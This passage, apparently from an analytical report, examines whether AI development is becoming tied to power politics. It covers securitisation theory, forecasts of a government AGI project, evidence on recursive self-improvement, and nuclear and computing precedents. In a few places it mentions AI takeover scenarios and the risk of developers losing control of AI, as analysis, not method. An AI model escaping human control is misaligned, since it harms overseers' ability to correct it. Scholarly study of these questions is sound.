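# Politicisation of high technology: how AI development may become tied to power politics between and within states

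## What does it mean for a technology to become political?

Some writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will tie technology to the struggle for power more tightly than ever. They expect the states and people competing for power to decide which of the most important technologies exist and who may use them.

We need to define "political" before we can test whether AI is becoming political. People call a technology political when a parliament argues about it, when an army wants it, or when it makes one group rich at another's expense. AI already fits all of these senses. Pethokoukis (2025) described it as becoming entangled in both party struggles and competition between countries. But these senses are loose, because a technology can fit all of them while engineers and customers still decide most of what happens to it.

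### Power politics

Power politics is politics in which actors judge choices by how they change relative power. Even when a trade deal would make two countries richer, a government that thinks this way wants to know which of them would gain more, and whether the other country could later turn its gain into weapons or leverage.

External power politics is the contest for power between states. A country practises it when it pays extra for gas shipped by sea because a cheaper pipeline would let a rival cut off its supply. No police force stands above states, and none of them can be sure what the others intend. This tends to produce what scholars call the security dilemma. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, when a state acts to protect itself, others cannot tell whether it means to defend or attack, so they take precautions of their own, and everyone ends up less secure.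 Talk of an AI race between the United States and China is about this kind of contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that at most one party could win such a race, which makes it a clear contest for relative power.

Internal power politics is the contest for power among rulers, rivals, companies and citizens within a state. A mayor who delays a useful bus line because a rival would get the credit is engaging in it on a small scale. The stakes can be much larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could concentrate power within and between countries, in the extreme case in one company or even one person.

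### From non-politicised to securitised

The best-known scale of how political an issue has become comes from security studies. In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) describe issues as ranging from non-politicised through politicised to securitised.

An issue is non-politicised when governments leave it alone and the public does not argue about it. A politicised issue is "part of public policy, requiring government decision and resource allocations", in the book's words, as quoted by Critical Legal Thinking. People may disagree fiercely about it, but under the normal rules. An issue becomes securitised when leaders present it as a threat to survival, "requiring emergency measures and justifying actions outside the normal bounds of political procedure", a definition that Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* takes from the same book. A technology is therefore politicised when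 its development or use is a matter of public decision and dispute, and securitised when somebody presents it as a matter of survival to justify measures outside the normal rules.

An issue moves up the scale to securitised through speech. Speech can change things as well as describe them, as when someone names a ship. In the same way, a speaker with standing, usually a minister or another member of the elite, declares that the nation, the economy or the climate is in mortal danger and asks for exceptional powers. The issue is securitised only if an audience agrees. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introductory chapter, uses the example of President François Hollande, who declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 that France was at war and obtained a state of emergency. If the audience had refused, his speech would have remained a "securitising move". The threat may be real, but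 the theory holds that somebody still has to argue for treating it as an emergency. Issues can also move back down the scale into ordinary bargaining, which Wæver generally preferred.

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) assume that the European Union, the United States and China have all securitised AI, and ask why their rules still differ so much. They measured which words tend to appear together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three use the same vocabulary to govern different things, with the EU treating AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to optimise, and China as social infrastructure.

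That's a useful warning about the word "safety", but it doesn't establish that AI is securitised in the 1998 sense. Counting words can't show whether a government has stepped outside its normal rules. Checking a product's paperwork before it goes on sale is routine regulation, and the EU passed its AI Act through the usual legislative process. On the scale above, that makes AI in Europe politicised.

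Companies have made clearer securitising moves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how thoroughly the big AI firms adopted the language of national security when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies favouring open markets and technological dynamism best served the country's security. The paper argues that once leadership in AI counts as a condition of national survival, a policy question with several reasonable answers becomes a yes-or-no question. The firms used the language of survival to argue for less government control, so a securitised technology need not be state-run.

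Scholars also dispute whether a clear line separates the top of the scale from the rest. In *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, Gad and Petersen (2011) reviewed 83 journal articles on the theory and report a recurring complaint that bureaucracies produce much of security policy through daily routine and that the line between normal and exceptional measures is blurred. This seems right for technology. An official who adds an item to a list of restricted goods may decide which countries get it without making a speech about survival or breaking any rule.

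### High and low politics

An older distinction separates high politics, which concerns survival and war, from low politics, which concerns trade, welfare and technical coordination. Realists, who put power and security at the centre of world affairs, traditionally ranked high politics above low politics. But Max (2025) notes in *High vs. Low AGI* that Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential realists, thought the distinction misplaced, because states use economic tools for military and political ends, and military and political tools for economic ends.

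Max takes a later view from the political scientist Tom Casier, who argues that policymakers make an issue high or low politics by how they classify it, and that no issue is either by nature. Casier studied the European Union and Russia, which kept trading, including in energy, while their security relations broke down. Most of the pipeline gas trade then collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The collapse counts less against Casier's argument because he held that conflict affects commerce mainly through deliberate political decisions, such as sanctions, rather than automatically.

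Max applies the pair to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across many kinds of task. "Low-AGI" is a commercial product whose makers answer to customers, regulators and public opinion, and work to quarterly earnings and release dates. "High-AGI" is an instrument of the state, built in secret for defence and intelligence by people who answer to a chain of command. In this scheme, the state imposes strategy on commerce when it limits exports, foreign investment and researchers' visas. Max leaves open whether such limits can permanently turn a commercial field into high politics.

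The distinction between "high" and "low" technology is a pair of ideal types that isn't based on a survey of real systems, and the boundary between them is not firm. Max acknowledges that commercial advances end up in state programmes because staff change jobs, engineers copy and spies steal. If the same model drafts advertisements and sorts intercepted messages, "high" and "low" describe the customer better than the technology.

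### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People arguing about technology and politics often conflate three claims: that artefacts embody political choices, that technology affects politics, and that power struggles determine which technology exists and who gets it.

In the classic essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued that a design can settle a dispute as firmly as a law. His most famous example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses wanted the bridges low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who travelled by bus. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, arguing that the rules kept buses off the parkways anyway.

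The mechanical tomato harvester is a stronger example, and it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost more than $50,000, so only big farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. As far as Winner knew, nobody had planned these results.

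He thought some technologies leave designers even less freedom. An atom bomb is so lethal that any owner, democratic or not, must keep it under a rigid chain of command. He distinguished this strict necessity from a looser compatibility, such as the one advocates of solar power saw between small local energy systems and democracy.

Hardly anyone denies that technology affects politics, which is a claim about technology's consequences. Television changed election campaigns even where politicians had no say in designing or selling the sets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same kind of claim about AI. It suggests that automated armed forces could make coups more likely, because whoever subverts the software that controls the weapons also gains control of the weapons.

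This section considers only the claim that power struggles shape technology. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) distinguishes AI's effect on how states project power from the effect of geopolitics on how AI develops. The two effects can reinforce each other, since a government that expects AI to decide wars has a reason to take charge of it. But even if that expectation is correct, the government might still leave the work to private firms, so evidence that AI matters to politics isn't enough to show that politics governs AI.

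One of Winner's own cases comes close to showing a technology become political. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher price, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had used them to destroy the moulders' union. He chose the machines to win a contest for power, and would have chosen a different technology if he had been seeking efficiency.

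Between states, the power struggle is often over who gets a technology. A state can gain power by sharing a technology as well as by withholding it. *Reframing Political Power in the Digital Constellation* (Kettemann, Bötticher and colleagues, 2023) calls the politically targeted spread of technical goods an investment in power politics. Private ownership can also serve state power. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how the United States preferred to privatise the internet and exploit it for international power instead of regulating it with other countries.

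### The four tests

The internet is hard to place on any single scale of politicisation, because a government gained power from a technology it had handed to companies. "Politicised" is also too weak a word for the claim under examination. Food additives are politicised, but no one expects them to determine the balance of power. This report uses four tests of its own to examine the parts of the question separately.

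- **Funding:** who pays for the technology? Subsidies and guaranteed government orders count as public money.
- **Direction:** who sets its goals, and who can stop the work?
- **Access:** who can refuse it to a would-be user?
- **Purpose:** does anyone use it to gain power over rivals, at home or abroad?

A technology that is political on all four counts is fully political. A phone recipe app can be compared with a state-owned plant that enriches uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Low enrichment produces reactor fuel, and much higher enrichment produces material for a bomb.

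| Test | Recipe app | State-owned enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Investors, advertisers, users | The treasury |
| Direction | The developer | A ministry or state agency |
| Access | The developer and the app stores | The government, through licences, secrecy and guards |
| Purpose | Profit | Energy independence, and perhaps the option of a weapon |
| Political on | None of the four | All four |

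Few real cases are this clear-cut. Urenco, a European enrichment company, is partly owned by German utilities and sells fuel to power stations, so it scores lower on funding and purpose than the plant in the table, though governments watch access to its centrifuges just as closely. Scores also change over time. TikTok began as an app for short videos, but in 2024 the US Congress passed a law ordering its Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The law changed TikTok's score on access considerably but barely affected its score on funding.

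### Frontier models, open weights and export controls

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model does its tasks well. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies usually keep the weights of these models on their own computers and let customers use the models over the internet, so a company can cut a customer off, or a government can order it to.

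An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once copies have spread, nobody can recall them.

An export control is a legal limit on passing goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. It can cover a computer chip, the machine that makes the chip, or the know-how behind either. Under American rules, even explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export. A government can use export controls to decide who gets a technology whose development it neither paid for nor directed. These controls work best on things that are hard to copy, such as chips, and very poorly on a file that thousands of people abroad have already downloaded.

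## What is the argument that AI will make leading technology fully political?

The argument has no single author. Investors, AI researchers and military strategists have put forward parts of it since about 2018, mostly to predict what governments will do and sometimes to urge them on. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Power increasingly rests on technology.
2. Advanced AI improves most other technologies, and it can replace soldiers, officials and researchers.
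3. Those who hold power or seek it see this and can act on it.
4. Those who leave AI to the market lose to those who do not.
5. So people come to make decisions about leading technology on grounds of power.

Each of the first four steps is an empirical claim that evidence could overturn. Step 1 would be wrong if states and factions with better technology gained little over their rivals. Step 2 would be wrong if AI remained an office tool, with weapons, energy and medicine advancing at their old pace and armies and ministries needing as many people as before. Step 3 would be weakened if leaders treated AI as just another industry, or if they tried to steer it and failed because the courts stopped them or the engineers left. Step 4 would be weakened if a country that left AI to private firms stayed ahead of one that directed it.

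Step 5, the conclusion, doesn't quite follow, because a government can gain power from AI and still let private firms fund and direct it. Extending the conclusion from AI to leading technology in general also requires advanced AI to stay scarce. If two governments control the only models that can design the best drugs and drones, they can decide who gets those products, but they lose that power if anyone can download such a model.

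### What kind of technological lead brings power?

*AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, from the Russian International Affairs Council, states the first step of the argument strongly, claiming that the most technologically advanced states gained undisputed military superiority and began to impose their will on less developed ones. This fairly describes much colonial conquest, but better technology doesn't guarantee control of a country. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 after twenty years of war against the best-equipped army in the world. Such cases don't refute the argument, which requires only that technology matter more than it used to.

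It's less clear what kind of lead matters. Spence (2019), in *The birth of AI nationalism*, recalls that resource-poor Prussia used railways and telegraphs to concentrate its troops and beat larger rivals. British engineers had built the first railways, but Prussian generals made better use of them in war. If AI follows that pattern, a government may gain more by getting its army and industry to use ordinary AI well than by taking over the laboratory with the best model.

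### Does AI speed up other technologies?

An AI that could do research should improve whatever people do research on, whereas most inventions help with only a few tasks. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth listed three ways progress in machine learning could upset relations between states. Commercial uses would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs. Military uses might, in the extreme case, give supremacy to whichever country invested earliest and most aggressively. He suspected that the third, a general speed-up of science and technology, would have the most profound effect, and imagined a country whose lead in AI let it build the first viable fusion reactor.

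This was speculation in 2018, but by late 2026 part of it had happened, most clearly in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check a formal proof without building or growing anything, so a system can make many attempts and keep the one that works. Biology is slower. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed that general-purpose models could design new proteins, which usually takes specialised biology software, although specialised models still helped to supply and choose the sequences. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets,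 according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). That rate is useful when testing is cheap, but somebody has to make and test each protein, and one that binds in a dish is still years of trials away from being a medicine.

The evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore strong for work that people can do and check on a computer, and promising for work that ends with a quick laboratory test. A big speed-up is still a forecast for the technologies that governments care most about, such as fusion reactors, submarines and chip factories, where people must build large things and wait to see whether they work.

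The other half of step 2 concerns people. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that AI could differ from earlier automation because it automates cognitive tasks, can spread quickly across the world, is a general-purpose technology, and matters to national security. Unlike the power loom, which replaced weavers, a system that could draft orders, inspect tax returns and fly drones would replace the people through whom a government rules.

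*The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take over* (2023) objects that AI cannot do some things, and that politics is an especially clear example. It argues that people and machines make decisions in very different ways, and that human aptitude is greatest in the strictly political part of politics. This may well be right about political leaders, but it matters less to the five-step argument, which doesn't require machines to have political judgement. A ruler who already has that judgement but lacks obedient clerks and soldiers would need only machines that carry out instructions.

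### AI that helps to build AI

The strongest form of step 2 involves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop the next generation of AI. If this made progress much faster, a lead of a few months could become enormous. A government that expected this would have little time to wait before acting.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its progress that are hard to reconcile. In one, reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), it said it had seen no significant speed-up. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

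The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the laboratory's improved position among the leading AI developers (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, now control part of the computing power that Google uses to develop future Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

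DeepMind's coding figures help explain how both accounts could be true. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) that AI made 91.3 per cent of the laboratory's internal code changes as of September. Yet only 11.9 per cent of the requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning a human had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the work or rewrote important parts.

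Huxiu also points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes up 40 per cent of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project would then be only about 1.6 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would be at most about 1.7 times faster, because the other 60 per cent would take as long as before. Training a large model takes months, and obtaining chips, power supplies and buildings takes longer. Research also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Outside closed settings such as games and proofs, there is often no automatic way to tell whether an idea was good.

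That last difficulty suggests another way to reconcile the two accounts. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep to its old trend. Self-improvement could then be a significant factor in DeepMind's results without pushing progress above that trend. It's also possible that something changed in the autumn, or that Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and he has a reason to make his laboratory sound formidable.

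Other companies have described a faster pace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that progress had clearly sped up since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work of AI research, as reported in cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026). Together, this evidence supports a modest version of step 2. AI already does a large share of the work of AI research, but nobody has yet shown a runaway acceleration. The five-step argument does not need one, since steady improvement in many technologies would be enough to interest military planners. Without a runaway acceleration, however, governments have years to bargain, buy and regulate, and much less reason to seize anything.

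### From national champions to a government project

Leaders noticed early that AI might matter to power. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students on the first day of school that AI was the future of all humankind and that the country that led in it would rule the world, as Brookings recounts in *Artificial intelligence and the future of geopolitics*. Such statements are easy to make, and Russia hasn't become one of the leading developers of AI. Step 3 also requires that leaders be able to act.

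Hogarth listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from the most common to the rarest. The list starts with funding research and setting standards, moves on to investing in companies and buying from them, then to blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships, and ends with nationalisation. He expected states to use the rarer measures much more often, and called the coming period "AI Nationalism". His main example was DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have stopped the sale or even tried to reverse it.

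He conceded that governments were far behind. The biggest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016 and had more expertise than any state. But he argued that states, though slow to start, gain great momentum once they move. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, employed nobody in 1941 and more than 100,000 people within three years.

One of Hogarth's smaller predictions was wrong. He expected the United States to bring no antitrust cases against Google or Amazon, because Washington would care more about strengthening its position against China. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, even though American officials were well aware of the rivalry with China. Hogarth himself wanted AI to become a global public good and thought nationalism was a dangerous path.

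The best-known forecast, which went much further, appeared in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He insisted that his main claim was descriptive and that this would happen whether or not people liked it.

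His argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He thought a lead of months in developing it might decide a war, so he found it absurd that the US government would leave the work to a start-up. He also argued that private companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no democracy would let a chief executive command what amounted to the most powerful weapon in the world. He expected the mood in Washington to change as AI made its next few leaps, as it had in early 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country and spending trillions within weeks.

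Aschenbrenner expected no military seizure of the laboratories. He thought the government's relationship with the leading AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, with the companies agreeing more or less voluntarily to merge their efforts. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electric power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Civilian uses would follow once the danger had passed, as they did with jet aircraft and nuclear energy. By the four tests, AI would be fully political for some years and partly political afterwards.

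The chapter's predictions are unusually easy to check because they are dated, and several people have tried. Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, found that by May 2026 events had confirmed eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure and falsified eight about political economy. One of the confirmed predictions was that electric power would be the binding constraint on growth. Dubach argues that vivid, dated stories are good at predicting things that follow regular trends, such as capital spending, but not things that depend on coalitions and elections.

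Some forecasts first counted as misses have since proved right. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), for which Anthropic's model Claude did most of the checking in March, named AI revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time of the check was $60 billion. According to *AI wasn't overhyped* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. Combining two companies is generous to the forecast, but the prediction was close.

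The government project had not appeared by December 2026. The leading laboratories were still competing private companies, and Congress had not appropriated trillions for a merged effort. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Washington has also intervened in other ways, well short of a merger. Aschenbrenner's window runs to the end of 2028, so his central prediction could still come true. So far, AI has advanced about as fast as he expected while the political response has lagged, which is evidence against a quick move from step 2 to step 3.

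Aschenbrenner's version also depends on keeping secrets. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the atomic bomb is a poor analogy because most military technologies developed differently. If the United States wants to keep China from having AGI, it must find a hard step that China can't reproduce. The software that turns a model into a useful agent is cheap and easy to copy, which leaves the chips and the enormous data centres as the possible hard steps. Open-weight models also weaken the case for secrecy. In *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard partly written by AI, Edison (2026) judged that Aschenbrenner's clearest error was forecasting that open models would fade, an error with consequences for his whole geopolitical case. A government gains less by keeping a laboratory's work secret if foreigners can download a model nearly as good a few months later.

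### Does the state that takes control win?

Writers who agree about AI's importance disagree about step 4. Spence supports it because he thinks only the state has the resources and legitimacy to harness AI broadly, even if companies make the breakthroughs. He expected governments to become stronger before they became weaker. He also thought China might have an advantage, because Google had declined to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested, while its Chinese counterpart Baidu welcomed work with the military.

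The claim about resources has held up poorly. American companies have funded the largest data centres in the world without waiting for government money, and the strongest models in late 2026 come from private American firms. Chinese developers, whose government directs industry far more closely, make the best open-weight models, but these are some months behind. This shows that a state can leave most of the funding and direction to companies and still be ahead. It doesn't refute step 4, because the two countries differ in much besides state direction, and American limits on chip sales hold China back. Legitimacy is a better reason for governments to step in, since no company can raise an army or compel its neighbours to accept a data centre.

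Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept the first three steps but reject the most obvious way of acting on them, a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect AI to become a basis of economic and military power, and consider it "inescapably" a matter of national security. But they argue that a rival that saw one country attempting such a project would expect permanent subordination if it succeeded, or disaster if its makers lost control of the AI. The rival would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project, first with spies and hackers and in the worst case with missiles.

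If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the government that tries most aggressively to seize the lead in AI may end up weaker than one that moves more quietly. Their own programme would still make AI very political. It calls for states to deter one another's bids for dominance, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and strengthen their economies and armies with AI. Governments would closely watch who gets chips and model weights, while companies kept building the models. Hendrycks and colleagues share the fears that led Aschenbrenner to a merged national project, but their programme would politicise access to AI and its purpose much more than the direction of its development. Whether rivalry really leaves governments no choice depends on what each side believes the other will do.

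Military writers have taken up the stronger version too. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, opens with a scenario in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, the Supreme Court allows the government to seize AI companies, and the administration takes control of OpenAI in 2027. Later, American and Chinese systems destroy each other and most advanced technology with them. The scenario is meant to make officers think, and Zweibelson doesn't estimate how likely it is, but it is still telling that he treats the state's seizure of AI companies as unremarkable.

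### A ruler merged with machines

The preprint *Road Not Taken* reaches the most extreme conclusion, though it denies that AI will take over. It argues that rulers have always commanded "Slave Intelligence", its term for the minds of the people who serve them, and that this is more versatile and more volatile than a machine. It also argues that societies will not hand power to AI to get better government, because a community that produces enough surplus can easily survive being badly run and so does not need "Optimal Rule".

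The rest of the argument depends on fear. New technology offers the prospect of permanent world domination, which makes competition between states so brutal that neither science nor politics observes any ethics. Ordinary people, too weak to protect themselves, ask for "a quasi-omnipotent protector, against artificial intelligence and foreign conquerors", and submit to him totally in return. They reward him with the technologies that might have produced a general AI, and he merges with machines to become superhuman before any independent AI can. Such a ruler might then end nation states and international politics by conquest.

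Fear drives this step of the five, as competition drives others. People exchange obedience for protection, as in the bargain Thomas Hobbes described in *Leviathan* in 1651, but with much more advanced technology. The preprint presents this outcome as likelier but not certain, since people's actions still decide the future.

This version also has the least evidence behind it. Nobody can merge a politician with a machine in the required sense, and frightened people may ask for a ban instead of a strongman. The remark about surplus is more useful because it counts against step 4. If rich societies can survive bad government for a long time, they can also survive leaving AI to the market when a planner would have done better. The pressure to take control would then come only from rivals strong enough to punish the mistake. *Road Not Taken* accordingly places the danger in relations between states,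 and a country with weak enemies or good allies would have little reason to choose the protector.

### Are the predictions themselves a bid for power?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it. He argues that by describing a catastrophe that only they can prevent, company leaders make themselves indispensable, justify enormous investment, and shift public debate from whether anyone should build AGI to who should build it first.

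O'Sullivan gives examples of what gets lost. Amazon's warehouse workers take instructions from algorithms, and content moderators suffer trauma for low pay, while governments set up bodies to study extreme risks from future systems. One such body was Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by Ian Hogarth. O'Sullivan also notes that since the middle of the last century, forecasters have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. In his view, that date is always close enough to justify investment now and far enough away to put off accountability.

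Aschenbrenner's motives are easy to question because he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essay, as The New Atlantis reports in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund stood to gain if investors believed him. That is a good reason to check his claims, but not to assume they're false, since people with money at stake have an incentive to be right as well as persuasive. His record on technology turned out to be good, and the number of mathematical problems AI has solved doesn't depend on his motives. The results of 2026 also make it harder to dismiss very capable AI as scholastic theory, though they fall short of the superintelligence that O'Sullivan was writing about.

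It's also hard to say what would count against O'Sullivan's theory. He wrote that the rhetoric serves companies that want minimal regulation. In September 2026, Anthropic called for slower development and offered outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, and OpenAI said it agreed. According to cnBeta, critics described this as an attempt to build a "regulatory moat" to keep out small competitors. They may be right. But if asking for less regulation and asking for more both prove that a company wants power, we can't test the theory by looking at which one a company asks for. A better test would be whether companies support rules that burden them more than their rivals.

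Even if O'Sullivan is entirely right, his objection casts doubt only on step 2 of the five-step argument, and it also describes how AI becomes political without that step. A prediction can work as a securitising move, because ministers who believe that superintelligence will decide who rules the world will act on that belief whether or not it is ever built. O'Sullivan makes this point himself when he complains that talk of a race with China makes restraint look unpatriotic. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he thinks that none of this is inevitable and that citizens could still decide what kinds of AI to build.

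## How political were earlier leading technologies?

Governments have paid for leading technologies before, kept them secret and fought over who could have them. People who expect AI to become political often call the coming struggle unprecedented, and that claim can be judged against four American cases: nuclear technology, computing, cryptography and semiconductors. These are not a fair sample, because politics shaped all four unusually heavily. They can show how political a technology has become at the extreme, but not how often that happens.

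### Nuclear technology

The United States built the atomic bomb with public money that most of Congress didn't know it was spending. Late in 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that going from a feasibility study to a weapon would cost about $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes Bush's warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush also feared that no committee would believe an atomic bomb was more than science fiction.

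Roosevelt approved funding for the Manhattan Project, and a few congressional leaders who knew its purpose helped hide the money inside larger bills, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. When Senator Harry Truman asked about the unexplained spending, the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop his investigation. Most of the project's workers didn't know they were helping to build a new kind of bomb, according to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*

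By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion, almost five times Vannevar Bush's estimate. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* converts this to $21.6 billion in 1996 prices, about a third of what the country spent on tanks during the war. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, received about 4 per cent. This split later made the technology easier to control. Soviet spies stole the bomb's design from Los Alamos, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own plants to make the plutonium.

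The U.S. Congress turned much of the wartime arrangement into peacetime law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took ownership of all fissionable material in the country (material such as plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). It also owned every plant that could make enough of the material for a bomb. Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and promised to compensate the holders. Companies could run the commission's plants under contract, but they couldn't own the material they produced.

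The Act also made information about atomic energy secret by default. Officials normally have to decide to classify a document, but the Act defined as "restricted data" everything about atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power, except what the commission chose to release. People came to call such information "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design on her own would be creating restricted data, even if she had never seen classified material. Anyone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States could face execution. The Act also barred exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. This shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

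In 1946, American nuclear technology was political by all four tests. The treasury paid for it, a federal commission directed the work and decided who had access, and its main purpose was military strength.

Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 although nobody urgently needed nuclear electricity. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history (Walker and Wellock, 2010), officials were afraid of losing prestige to Britain and, much worse, to the Soviet Union. In 1953 Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries hungry for energy would gravitate towards the Soviet Union if it won.

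The new Act let companies build and own reactors and gave them access to technical data. Some utility executives had asked for this, but the industry was cautious because nuclear plants would cost much more than coal or oil plants and might have accidents. The commission therefore offered to do research for companies in its own laboratories, subsidise some of their own research and lend them fuel without charge for seven years. Some members of Congress still thought private industry was too slow, and a 1956 bill ordering the government to build six pilot plants itself failed by a narrow margin. The government owned all the fuel until 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Johnson (1964) called the government ownership requirement "no longer appropriate" for a growing civilian industry.

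In this case, a government brought in private companies to win a contest with a rival. Nuclear technology became less political in its funding and direction, but much of its purpose was still relative power, and nobody could handle the fuel without a licence. The secrecy rules for weapons also survived. In 1979 the Justice Department won a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author said he had used only public sources. The department dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

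### Computing and the internet

The first American electronic computers were military projects too. The Army paid for ENIAC, which was first used in 1945 for a hydrogen bomb calculation. From 1945 to 1960, the government supplied roughly three-quarters of the funding for American computing, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). IBM built its 701 computer, also called the Defense Calculator, partly because it could count on the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories to buy one each. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s.

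Yet Congress never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for computers. IBM could sell machines to banks and insurers as well as to the Air Force, and its commercial customers soon mattered more. The federal share of funding for computer research and development fell to about 25 per cent by the mid-1970s and 15 per cent in 1979, before the Reagan administration's military build-up brought it back to about 20 per cent. These figures understate the government's role, because companies mostly did development, such as getting the next product ready for sale. The National Research Council points out that the government was still paying for about 40 per cent of the research.

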